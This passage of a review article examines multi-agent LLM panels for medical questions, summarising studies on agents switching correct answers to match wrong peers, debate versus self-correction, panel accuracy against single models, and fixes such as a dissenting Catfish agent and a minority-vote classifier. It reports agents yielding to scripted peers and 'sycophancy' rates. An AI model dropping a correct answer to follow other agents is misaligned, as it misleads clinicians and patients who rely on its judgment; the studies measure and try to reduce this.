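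All 33 biases lowered accuracy on both sets. The median loss was 12 percentage points for both cognitive biases and prejudices. Premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before checking it, caused the largest loss, 32 points on MedQA. The biases therefore affected the final diagnosis despite the consultation. The published results don't show whether they also spread to the specialist, because they cover accuracy, tests and the number of diagnoses considered, but not the specialist's own opinions.

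The losses may also be overstated, because every bias is compared with the same 25 baseline answers. The baseline on MedQA was 80%, while Liu and colleagues' simulated doctor, using the same model, scored about 60% on the full set of 214 cases. The 25 cases may have been easier, which would not bias the comparison. But if the baseline run was lucky, all 33 biases would look more harmful than they are.

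A standing instruction also differs from an early mistake because it is still in the doctor's prompt at the final diagnosis. When Liu and colleagues presented nine of the same biases as passing suggestions instead, accuracy on 50 cases ranged from 44% to 52%, against a baseline of 50%. Premature closure lowered accuracy by 2 points, compared with 32 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different cases and numbers of turns, but much of the earlier loss may have come from the model following its instructions.

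### One wrong colleague or two

*Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent does when its colleagues are wrong, which is the more relevant question for a panel. The experiment used medical questions and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. An agent first answered alone, then again after reading one or two scripted colleagues, who gave a wrong answer that the agent had not chosen.

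A single colleague who stated a wrong answer without reasons changed none of 20 answers. Two colleagues with the same wrong answer changed 15 of 40, and in 12 of those 15 cases the agent had been right. Agents adopted a confidently stated answer in 42 of 100 cases and a hedged one in 14. On harder questions, one colleague whose reasons referred to details of the case persuaded agents 73% of the time, as did two colleagues with generic reasons. Agents therefore respond to arguments as well as to how many colleagues disagree with them, but here all the arguments were for wrong answers.

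The effect was larger for images. The model had to say whether a medical device such as a tube was visible on each of 150 chest X-rays. Alone, it was right on 143. After two colleagues introduced as senior radiologists gave the wrong answer, it agreed with them on 92.

These rates depend on the instructions. A prompt that asked for critical review cut adoption on the hard text questions from 64% to 12%. But an agent that resists wrong colleagues may also resist correct ones, which these figures don't measure.

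Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both resistance and receptivity to peers on general questions. They first recorded which questions each of 23 models answered correctly alone, then showed the models scripted peers giving a wrong answer. The table shows how many of the right answers the models changed to the peers' wrong one.

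| Peers | Academic questions (MMLU) | Hard science questions (GPQA) | Factual recall, no options (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one who is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

More accurate models gave up fewer right answers. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and giving in was −0.92. Lucky guesses, which a model has no grounds to keep, explain only part of this. To account for guessing, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at the answers that models had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

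Size made no difference among these models, the smallest of which has 14 billion parameters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* did find a difference, but its sample included much smaller models.

The models that best held on to right answers when their peers were wrong were also slower to accept a correction when their peers were right. Prompts meant to strengthen resistance also made models less open to correction. The most effective published prompt preserved 7.9 points of right answers on MMLU but reduced accepted corrections by 15.3 points. Only reasoning through the question before answering improved both, and only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. In those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and openness to correction by 9.6.

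That result suggests that exchanges between medical agents are most dangerous when the answer depends on recall, where the models gave in most. An agent can check its colleagues' opinion on a drug dose by recalculating it from the patient's weight, but it has to recall whether vancomycin works against *Pasteurella*. Medical questions mix calculation and recall, so the general rates can't be applied to them directly. In Nguyen and colleagues' exam panels, more than half of the lone agents with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one.

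Group labels alone can change how often agents adopt a wrong answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, seven unlabelled peers who gave the same wrong answer persuaded 13.3% of agents. With no other change, the figure fell to 4.2% when the program assigned the peers to a different colour group from the agent's, and rose to 16.4% when they belonged to the same group. Asking the agents to reason step by step halved the figure for unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels. Nobody has tested whether labels such as "surgeon" and "cardiologist" work in the same way.

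### Conformity or too much text

An agent may change its answer after a debate because it follows the majority or because the extra text in its prompt disrupts its reasoning. *The Cost of Consensus* (May 2026) distinguishes between these explanations. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice, under one of three conditions. In debate, each copy read the reasoning and answers of the other nine. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, which added text but no opinions about the question.

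None of the questions was medical. One set had arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and the other had university-level questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The team's answer was the most common one among its agents.

| Model and questions | Self-correction | Unrelated text | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
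| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate scored below self-correction in every row, though for Llama the differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. One Qwen agent answering once got 25.6% of the arithmetic problems right. Debate more than doubled that score, but so did self-correction, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have missed self-correction's advantage.

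Ministral's arithmetic results are an example of disturbance. The team's score fell by 17 points when agents were shown unrelated text and by 28 when they were shown each other's reasoning. In the last round of debate, 70% of the agents that had the right answer abandoned it. Agreement within the team was lower after debate (42.3%) than after self-correction (55.2%), so these agents were not moving towards a majority.

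Qwen's academic answers look more like conformity. After debate, 90.1% of agents agreed on the most common answer, compared with 80.5% after unrelated text and 81.7% after self-correction. The agents converged only when they read text about the question, and the team became less accurate.

Agents that conform may not lose more right answers than they would alone. On arithmetic, Qwen agents gave up a right answer in the last round 6.9% of the time in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% with unrelated text. The first exchange may have had a larger effect, because the teams had already begun to converge by the last round.

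The paper's text describes its "modal sycophancy rate", which reaches 85.5%, as the rate at which agents abandon their own reasoning for the majority's answer. But the tables define it as the share of agents whose answer matches the majority's, whether or not they changed their answer. In a test with a reasoning model, the rate was between 93.8% and 97.4% because most agents had agreed from the start, and only 2.2–6.1% changed their answers in any round.

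A technical limit can also look like a failure of debate. In an earlier run on the academic questions, the program cut off replies after 350 tokens. By the last round of debate, 82% of Ministral's replies ended before they reached an answer, and the team scored 26 points below self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3 points.

Medical panels have fewer agents, assigned roles and usually larger models, so these scores are a poor guide to how accurate such a panel would be, but the method still applies. None of the medical experiments above included both a second look without colleagues and a second look with irrelevant text, so they can't separate conformity from disturbance. The reasoning model's results also suggest that findings from small models may not generalise. On 100 academic questions, debate raised its team's score from 86% to 90%, while self-correction reached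 87%.

### What an agent still represents after giving in

When an agent does join the majority, its reply doesn't show whether the model has lost track of the reasons for its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for those reasons in the model's internal activity, using general-knowledge questions with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, for example, a model has to get from the building to Spain, then to Madrid. The agent first answered correctly. Three scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again, with no mention of Spain at any point.

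Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens, a tool that converts a model's internal activity into a ranking of the words it is close to producing, at the moment the second answer began. They checked whether the middle step, here Spain, ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 possible tokens. The score is how often it did, minus how often an unrelated name did. A score of 0 means both appeared equally often, and the maximum is 1.

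They then repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score of those that gave in, visible | Score of those that gave in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

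In three of the four models, agents that had just given the majority's answer still represented the step that led to their own first answer. Llama did so only when its first answer was hidden, so the model must be able to work out the step again from the question.

This doesn't mean that the agent privately believes its first answer. The words "Sagrada Família" may activate the concept of Spain even in a model that has fully accepted Rome. Ni and Zou make a similar distinction, and they tested whether the missing step still had any influence. When they pushed the model's internal activity towards that step, the original answer came back in up to 41% of tries for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated name. In Gemma and Llama the push had almost no effect. So some models can still be steered back to the right answer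 after the agent has given in, but this didn't hold for every model tested.

Reading the internal activity did not produce better answers either. For all four models, when three copies debated freely, a first-round vote based on the lens readings was slightly less accurate than a vote based on the stated answers.

The cat-bite question has the same structure, with *Pasteurella* as the unstated step between the bite and the drug. No one has made this measurement on a medical panel, so it is unknown whether the model still represented that step when the professor switched. Ni and Zou also used only facts for which the model got both steps right, between 3% and 9% of those they tried. If the professor's first vote was a lucky guess, the model may never have represented *Pasteurella* at all.

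Hiding the first answer has a closer parallel in medical systems, since agents in MedAgents and in Nguyen and colleagues' version of it often vote without their own earlier opinion in the prompt. A similar omission took the smaller Qwen model from rarely giving in to nearly always giving in. But Nguyen and colleagues' lone dissenters usually switched even when the prompt included their full analyses. They may have been less sure of their answers than Ni and Zou's agents, which were defending facts they knew.

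## Accuracy of panels against a single model

A panel that loses some correct minority views may still be worth using if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. Figures that Nguyen and colleagues published for Qwen3-32B on MedQA allow a rough estimate of both effects. When only one of the three agents was right in the first vote, the panel gave the right answer 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking an agent at random. This lowered its overall accuracy by about 0.7 points. It gained about 2 points on the other questions, mostly because two agents with the right answer outvoted one with a wrong answer. Its final accuracy was 83.3%, slightly above the first-vote average of 82.0%.

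On this exam, majority votes raised the panel's accuracy more than lock-in lowered it. But self-consistency scored higher than the panel, at 86.3%, with five model calls instead of the panel's nine.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

A fair test gives the panel and the single model the same underlying model, the same questions and the same amount of computation. Computation is the hardest to match because a panel writes several times as much text as a model that answers once. A single model also improves when it can write more, either by reasoning step by step or by answering repeatedly. The natural comparison for a panel is therefore self-consistency, which takes the most common of a single model's repeated answers, with about the same amount of computation.

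Whether a panel is more accurate than a single model can depend on which single-model baseline it is compared with. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200 questions from each of several sets and ran panels and single-model prompts on the same models, DeepSeek-V3 for text and Qwen-VL-Max for images.

| | MedQA | PubMedQA | PathVQA (images) | VQA-RAD (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
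| One model, plain question | 77.5% | 80.6% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| One model, step by step | 87.3% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| Step by step, with self-consistency | 89.9% | 83.4% | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| MedAgents | 85.3% | 83.9% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| ColaCare | 84.7% | 83.5% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| MDAgents | 78.8% | 77.2% | 72.3% | 67.9% |

On MedQA, MedAgents scored almost 8 points higher than a single model asked the plain question, but almost 5 points lower than step-by-step self-consistency. Comparing it only with the plain question would have shown a large benefit from the panel. MedAgents and self-consistency were nearly equal on PubMedQA, and MedAgents led by 7.5 points on the radiology images of VQA-RAD. Each score has an uncertainty of roughly 2 to 4 points, so the radiology result is the only clear win for a panel in the table. Smaller models trained specifically on medical images scored about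 89–91% on the two image sets, well above both methods.

### Hard questions and the models of early 2025

Results on MedicalAgentsBench, a set of 862 hard questions, seem at first to favour panels. Shao and colleagues tested the methods in January and February 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They ran each method three times and averaged the results.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
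|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 19.7% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Step by step, with self-consistency | 19.4% | 25.9% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| Self-Refine | 20.8% | 27.3% | 29.2% | 32.7% |
| MultiPersona | 20.0% | 27.9% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| MedAgents | 18.3% | 25.9% | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| MDAgents | 17.2% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 35.2% |

MultiPersona scored above step-by-step prompting with all four models, and MedAgents scored below it with all four. MDAgents had the highest score of all with o3-mini but trailed step-by-step prompting with the other three models. The differences are small compared with the noise. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 1.6 points, and the paper's text gives slightly lower scores for o3-mini than its table does (35.1% for MDAgents, 34.1% for MultiPersona and 32.7% for step-by-step prompting). Repeated runs also don't measure how much the scores depend on the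 choice of questions. With 862 questions, a score near 33% would vary by about 1.6 points from one sample of questions to another, although this matters less when two methods answer the same questions.

Shao and colleagues conclude that agents raise o3-mini's score by 5 to 7 percentage points, from 27.8% on the plain questions. Most of that gain came from step-by-step prompting, which needs no panel. MDAgents added another 2.2 points, or about 19 questions.

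Even the 27.8% is probably too low a baseline, because o3-mini was one of the models whose mistakes decided which questions entered the benchmark. Some of those mistakes will have been due to chance, so a second attempt by any method should answer some of the questions correctly. On the questions from MMLU-Pro, o3-mini's score rose from 15.0% to 40.3% when the prompt merely asked for reasoning, which o3-mini does anyway. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may be circular.

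Self-consistency lowered the score with all four models, as voting tends to do on questions chosen for their difficulty. This question set therefore puts the method that a panel most needs to beat at a disadvantage. Cost counts against panels, however, because GPT-4o with agents cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as o3-mini alone and scored about the same, at 25–30%.

Later results on the same 862 questions suggest that added knowledge helps more than added specialists. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for weaknesses in the panel's reasoning. The system responds with a brief of relevant evidence, a newly recruited specialist, or both. With GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy was 36.0% with the evidence alone and 33.9% when the specialist was simply added to it. With GPT-4o-mini,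 the same change lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 23.0%. One suggested reason is that the specialist and the evidence addressed the same weakness, so the specialist added little.

### Newer models

The audit by Zhu and colleagues compares a single model with six panel designs, using more recent models. It tests four models on each of six question sets, with about 100 questions per pairing. Each cell below gives the single model's score, then the average score of the six panels.

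| | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-8B (text) or Qwen3-VL-8B (images) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (text) or GLM-4.6V (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 93 → 92.3 | 94 → 93.2 | 81 → 81.2 | 93 → 90.8 |
| PubMedQA | 79 → 78.3 | 77 → 69.7 | 76 → 74.7 | 71 → 71.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 66 → 70.8 | 46 → 47.8 | 17 → 16.0 | 33 → 33.7 |
| PathVQA | 83 → 80.5 | 76 → 75.0 | 67 → 64.2 | 78.9 → 74.0 |
| VQA-RAD | 69 → 75.2 | 76 → 72.5 | 61 → 67.5 | 82 → 75.3 |
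| SLAKE | 93 → 92.8 | 92 → 91.8 | 77 → 81.5 | 88 → 88.2 |

The panels' average was higher in nine of the 24 pairings and lower in fifteen. Counting each design separately gives 144 comparisons, of which the panels won 57, tied 17 and lost 70. The imbalance comes entirely from one design, HealthcareAgent, which lost 18 of its 24 comparisons. The other five designs together won 52 and lost 52.

The totals are just as close. Across all pairings, the single models gave 1,765 right answers out of 2,395. MAC gave 1,780, ColaCare 1,779, MDAgents 1,773, ReConcile 1,763, MedAgents 1,755 and HealthcareAgent 1,681. Zhu and colleagues did not give the single model extra attempts to match the computing the panels used, so most of these designs used more computing to reach about the same score.

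Panels did worse against a single model that was already strong. When the single model scored at least 80%, panels beat it in 14 comparisons and scored lower in 34. When it scored below 80%, panels beat it in 43 and scored lower in 36, so they did not always help there either. Qwen3-8B scored 17% on the ten-option questions of MedXpertQA, not far above guessing, and its panels averaged 16%. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on PubMedQA, and its panels scored lower under every design.

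Chance may explain part of this pattern. A score near 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of more than 4 points, and all six panels in a pairing are compared with the same single-model score. If that score is low by chance, all six panels look better. On VQA-RAD, Gemini-3-Flash scored only 69% alone, although it had the best single-model score on both other image sets, and all six of its panels beat it. GLM-4.6V had the best single-model score on VQA-RAD, 82%, and five of its six panels scored lower. Running the two single models again would show how much of this was due to chance.

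### Rescued and ruined answers

A panel can match a single model's score while getting different questions right. Suppose the single model is right on a share $A$ of the questions. The panel rescues a share $r$ of the wrong answers and ruins a share $s$ of the right ones. The panel's accuracy is then

$$A(1-s) + (1-A)\,r$$

and it matches the single model when

$$\frac{r}{s} = \frac{A}{1-A}$$

A model that scores 93% gives about 13 right answers for every wrong one. If its panel changes three of the 93 right answers in every 100 to wrong ones, it has to correct three of only seven wrong answers to match the model's score, and some of those seven may be errors in the answer key. A model that scores 33% gives about one right answer for every two wrong ones, so its panel can score higher than the model even if it changes right answers to wrong ones at nearly twice the rate at which it corrects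 wrong ones. This arithmetic gives a reason, besides chance, why panels look better on hard questions. A panel could be equally likely to change a right answer to a wrong one on both exams, yet score lower than the model only on the easy one.

A panel can tie with a single model by changing none of its answers, or by correcting ten and spoiling ten others. Both kinds of tie occurred in Hao and colleagues' debates. The difference would matter to a hospital, because in the second case the panel introduced ten errors, and because a doctor who could recognise the ten corrections would want to keep them. Total scores can't distinguish the two cases, so a researcher has to compare the answers question by question, with a second run of the single model as a control.

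### Open-ended reports on difficult cases

Multiple-choice scores leave out much of what a consultation is for, such as setting priorities and planning treatment. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested these skills with 300 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 110 to calibrate a judge model against ratings by six physicians and 190 to evaluate eight newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol. In an adaptation of MedAgents, each model played up to five specialists, who wrote separate opinions and then voted on a joint report for up to five rounds. The final opinion was written in a last step.

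The judge rated reports from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. In the structured version, the final report scored higher than the leading specialist's separate opinion on every criterion applied to both. The gain was 0.52 points for identifying the most important problems, 0.38 for factual accuracy and 0.36 for coherent reasoning. The score for the quality of the conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis, rose by only 0.11, from 1.27 to 1.38. On that criterion the judge's ratings differed from the physicians' by 1.67 points on average, so the gain is almost no evidence that the panel diagnosed more patients correctly.

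The experiment also doesn't show that discussion caused the improvement. The final step received the case, every specialist's opinion, the latest report and all the reviews, while the specialist had only the case. A complete run used about 107,000 tokens per case for free-form reports and 133,000 for structured ones. Bokov and colleagues state that they made no comparison using equal amounts of computing, so they can't separate the effect of interaction from that of extra samples and review. Giving the final step the five opinions without any votes would be a useful control.

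Reports that took more rounds of discussion did not score higher. Reports accepted after one round averaged 2.53, those that took two rounds averaged 2.42, and those that took three or more averaged 2.44. This is weak evidence against discussion, because GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best reports and usually finished in one round. The panels agreed unanimously on 97.8% of reports, but of the conclusions the judge scored, 63% received a 0 or a 1.

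A smaller test also found a modest gain. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), Gemini-3.8-Flash, one of four judge models, scored answers to 120 questions about health checkups. The average score rose from 1.70 out of 2 with a single agent to 1.80 with several. The number of answers with a critical failure barely changed, from 18 to 16.

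### The best case for panels

Outside medicine, panels have outscored a single model given the same amount of computing. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 academic questions, allowing each method up to about 20 times the computing of one step-by-step answer. One answer scored 64.3%, self-consistency 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model write drafts, further copies read and improve them, and a last one merges the results. It resembles a synthesiser without personas or votes. Self-consistency stopped improving at about ten answers, whereas mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. If that holds for medical questions, merging drafts could reach answers that voting can't.

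The lead over self-consistency is less certain than it looks, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points and Wunderlich and colleagues chose the best settings using the same questions that produced the scores. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found the opposite with models that reason at length. They matched the tokens spent on reasoning and used questions that require several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0% and a panel with different roles 36.5%. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens.

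The two studies may disagree because their single models can use a computing budget in different ways. Llama-3.1 does not reason at length on its own, so extra calls are a useful way to give it more computation. A reasoning model can use the same budget for one longer chain of thought, which is closer to how the strongest current models work. But when Tran and Kiela requested equal budgets from Gemini 2.5, a single call produced much less visible reasoning than it was allowed, and a panel's several calls produced more than the single call did. Some of a panel's apparent advantage can therefore come from producing more reasoning under the same nominal budget.

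Tran and Kiela also predict that panels should help when a single model makes poor use of a long or cluttered prompt. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025) reports a result that fits this prediction, from a test of whether models could recognise headaches caused by another disease. With simple prompts, the panel helped only the largest model. With long prompts based on clinical guidelines, the panel beat the single model for every model tested, while the single model gained nothing from the guidelines. The largest model's F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.542 alone with a simple prompt and 0.605 in the panel with guidelines.

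The strongest medical result comes from *ClinicalAgents* (2026), whose system revises its conclusions as it checks them against evidence. On GPT-5.2 it scored 0.511 on average, compared with 0.458 for self-consistency with seven samples, and used about 22% as many tokens. Going from three samples to seven raised the self-consistency score by only 0.001, so more sampling was unlikely to close the gap. The designers tested their own system, which usually favours the new method. They also ran MedAgents on the same model, and it scored lower than ClinicalAgents and used more tokens, so the advantage comes from this design rather than from panels in general. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) similarly found that multi-agent workflows improved treatment advice in some settings, and that results depended on both the model and the design.

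## Changes to the panel that protect a correct minority

Researchers have proposed changes to the panel's discussion, final count, synthesiser and choice of models. Some help only if at least one agent starts with the right answer. Others are meant to work even when all the agents make the same mistake.

### An agent appointed to disagree

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, added an agent whose job is to object. They call it the Catfish Agent, after the idea that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them alive by keeping them moving. The agent is meant to prevent what they call silent agreement, where a panel reaches an answer without real discussion, criticism or checking.

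A moderator agent rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced. It answers basic questions itself, and the Catfish comments on its reasoning. For intermediate questions, the Catfish joins a team of experts under a specialty the moderator assigns, and it objects when it finds a missed diagnosis or a weak argument. The discussion ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if two objections in a row change nothing. Advanced questions pass through several teams, and the Catfish picks its own specialty and moves between the teams. Its tone ranges from a gentle request to consider alternatives to an open challenge, depending on how readily the agents agree.

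Wang, Yan and colleagues measured silent agreement on the hard MedQA and PubMedQA questions in MedicalAgentsBench.

| | MedQA, all questions | MedQA, wrong answers only | PubMedQA, all questions | PubMedQA, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents | 64.0% silent | 61.9% silent | 89.0% silent | 90.7% silent |
| MDAgents | 61.0% | 68.1% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Panel with a Catfish | 17.0% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 14.3% |

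The researchers conclude that silent agreement is the dominant type of failure in the two older designs, but it was nearly as common when those designs were right. If silent agreement made errors much more likely, it would be much more common among the wrong answers than among all answers. For MedAgents on MedQA it was slightly less common among the wrong answers, so MedAgents was wrong a little less often on questions with silent agreement than on the others.

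Wang, Yan and colleagues also report a statistically significant association between silence and errors for both older designs. Their figure for MDAgents matches a calculation that pools the two question sets. For MedAgents, pooling alone could produce an association, because MedAgents made more errors and was silent more often on PubMedQA than on the other set. Even a real association would not show that silence causes errors. Agents that all misread a case in the same way have nothing to disagree about, so the error may cause the silence.

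A better test is to remove the Catfish and see what changes. The team did this with GPT-4o on 100 MedQA questions and counted silence only in the intermediate cases.

| Version | Right answers, of 100 | Silent intermediate cases | Right answers in the other intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Catfish | 36 | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Catfish advises the moderator only | 39 | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
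| Catfish in the teams only | 44 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45 | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50 | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

The full version got 14 more questions right than the version without a Catfish, which is good evidence that the Catfish helped but weaker evidence that it helped by breaking the silence. Without a Catfish, the panel was right on 38% of the intermediate cases it discussed and on 36% of all its other questions, so discussion alone made little difference. The gain could also come from the extra review that the Catfish adds, since no version of the panel had an equally long review by an agent that wasn't told to object. The adjusted tone added five correct answers, but a difference of that size could be chance, since even the number of cases that the moderator rated intermediate varied from 30 to 43.

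The Catfish panel's headline result is a 12.7-point lead over DeepSeek-R1, but the panel ran on o3-mini, a different base model. MDAgents on o3-mini is a closer comparison. It scored about 35% on the same 862 questions in Shao and colleagues' tests, while the Catfish panel's scores work out to about 45%. That lead is large, although it comes from separate runs by two teams.

With GPT-4o, the Catfish panel scored about 33% and self-consistency about 25%. Nearly half of this lead comes from PubMedQA, where the panel scored 37% and self-consistency 6%. An automatic prompt search scored 31% on PubMedQA without any panel, so much of the gain there may not require dissent. The lead over the older panels, MedAgents and MDAgents, is also smaller if measured against the scores that Shao and colleagues report. They give 25.9% and 24.2% for the same model and questions, while the scores used in the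 comparison average about 20% and 16%. None of these comparisons gave the methods equal amounts of computing. On three sets of 50 image questions, the Catfish panel got one to three more questions right per set than the better of the two older panels.

A panel can undo a successful objection, as one published case shows. A woman with type 1 diabetes and kidney disease needed a change of treatment, and the first team favoured dapagliflozin or a closely related drug. The Catfish, acting as a kidney specialist, objected that this would not lower her blood pressure enough and warned about her potassium level. The team switched to amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. The next team, which the Catfish did not challenge, went back to dapagliflozin, and the final decision reached the answer counted as correct only after another round of criticism. The first objection also left out the standard reason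 to avoid dapagliflozin in this patient, which is that such drugs can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in people with type 1 diabetes.

A Catfish agent can keep a discussion open long enough for a correct minority to be heard. It is less suited to correcting errors that all the agents share, because it has no more information than they do. The devil's-advocate instruction in *Unanimously Wrong* overturned no consensus answers.

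### Deciding when to overrule the majority

Minority Sentinel leaves the discussion alone and changes how the votes are counted. In He and colleagues' debates, 686 of the 1,754 general questions still ended in a two-to-one split. The minority was right in only about a quarter of these, so the program needs a way to identify those cases.

It extracts 22 measurements from the log of each debate. Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it brought new arguments and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the votes. The other eight are ratings of the arguments by GPT-4o, which does not see the correct answer. A conventional machine-learning program called LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, turns the measurements into an estimate of the probability that the minority is right. The rule is then

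$$\text{overrule the majority if } P(\text{minority right} \mid \text{log}) > \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ ranges from 0.60 to 0.94 across question sets. He and colleagues chose each value to give the largest net gain, provided the program kept at least 95% of the majority answers it should keep.

| Rule for split votes | Answers rescued | Answers ruined | Net change over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
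| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| Minority Sentinel without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | +1.4 points |

The Sentinel rescued fewer answers than the GPT-4o judge but also ruined far fewer. It worked nearly as well without GPT-4o's ratings, so most of the useful information came from the agents' behaviour. The judge may have done less damage than the table suggests, because the rescued and ruined answers in the first row add up to all 686 splits. The ruined count therefore includes every unsuccessful reversal, even when the majority was wrong too.

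The gain of 1.7 points is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. A single threshold for all six question sets would have gained at most 1.1 points. Results also varied by subject. On arithmetic, the Sentinel rescued 11 answers and ruined none, perhaps because a minority can point to a specific mistake in the calculation. It rescued 16 and ruined 7 on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, and rescued 3 and ruined 2 on common-sense questions. Medical questions depend heavily on factual knowledge, so the arithmetic result is a poor guide to them.

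Such a rule would also work only if the medical panel still disagreed on enough questions when the rule was applied. The Sentinel uses the votes after two rounds of debate, when 39% of its questions were still split. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with three copies of Qwen3-32B, only about 3% of MedQA questions were still split after one exchange. A rule for that panel would have to use the first votes, and it would need training on medical cases with known answers. Even then, it could select only an answer that some agent gave, so it couldn't correct a panel that was unanimous and wrong.

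### Training the synthesiser to disagree with its specialists

A synthesiser can in principle correct a unanimous panel, if it learns when to distrust the specialists. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMedAgent-RL*, trained one to answer questions about medical images. A first model sends the question to a department, and three specialist agents answer separately. The synthesiser, called the "attending physician", then receives the image, the question and the three answers, and decides on an answer. It is a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the specialists are usually larger models, such as OpenAI's o3.

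The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the program adjusts it to make the better ones more likely. For each training question, the model writes eight answers. An answer earns 1 point if it is correct and half a point if it has the required format. The program then compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

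Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

That is a problem when the specialists are all wrong, because the model may follow them in all eight attempts. Xia and colleagues therefore trained the model in three stages, first on questions that all the specialists had answered correctly, then on questions where some were wrong, and finally on questions where all were wrong. They increased the bonus for varied answers at each stage, to make the model more likely to try something the specialists had not suggested.

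To test the result, the researchers selected 400 questions that all three specialists had answered wrong, 200 from PathVQA and 200 from another image set, OmniMedVQA. The model had trained on other PathVQA questions but not on OmniMedVQA.

| | PathVQA | OmniMedVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Untrained model with the specialists' answers | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Model trained on example answers | 10.0% | 7.5% |
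| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 26.5% | 23.0% |

A model that only chose among the specialists' answers would score zero on these questions, so the trained model must sometimes have chosen an answer that no specialist gave. Xia and colleagues suggest that it learned to use correct fragments of the specialists' reasoning. It may instead have learned that a unanimous panel is sometimes wrong and that it should try another option. Random guessing scores 25% on a question with four options and 50% on a yes-or-no question, so scores of 23.0% and 26.5% are not evidence of medical insight. The untrained model scored far below chance because it tended to choose the same wrong options as the specialists. Researchers could test Xia and colleagues' explanation by giving the trained model the specialists' answers without their reasons. If it still scored 23%, the reasoning fragments could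 not explain the improvement.

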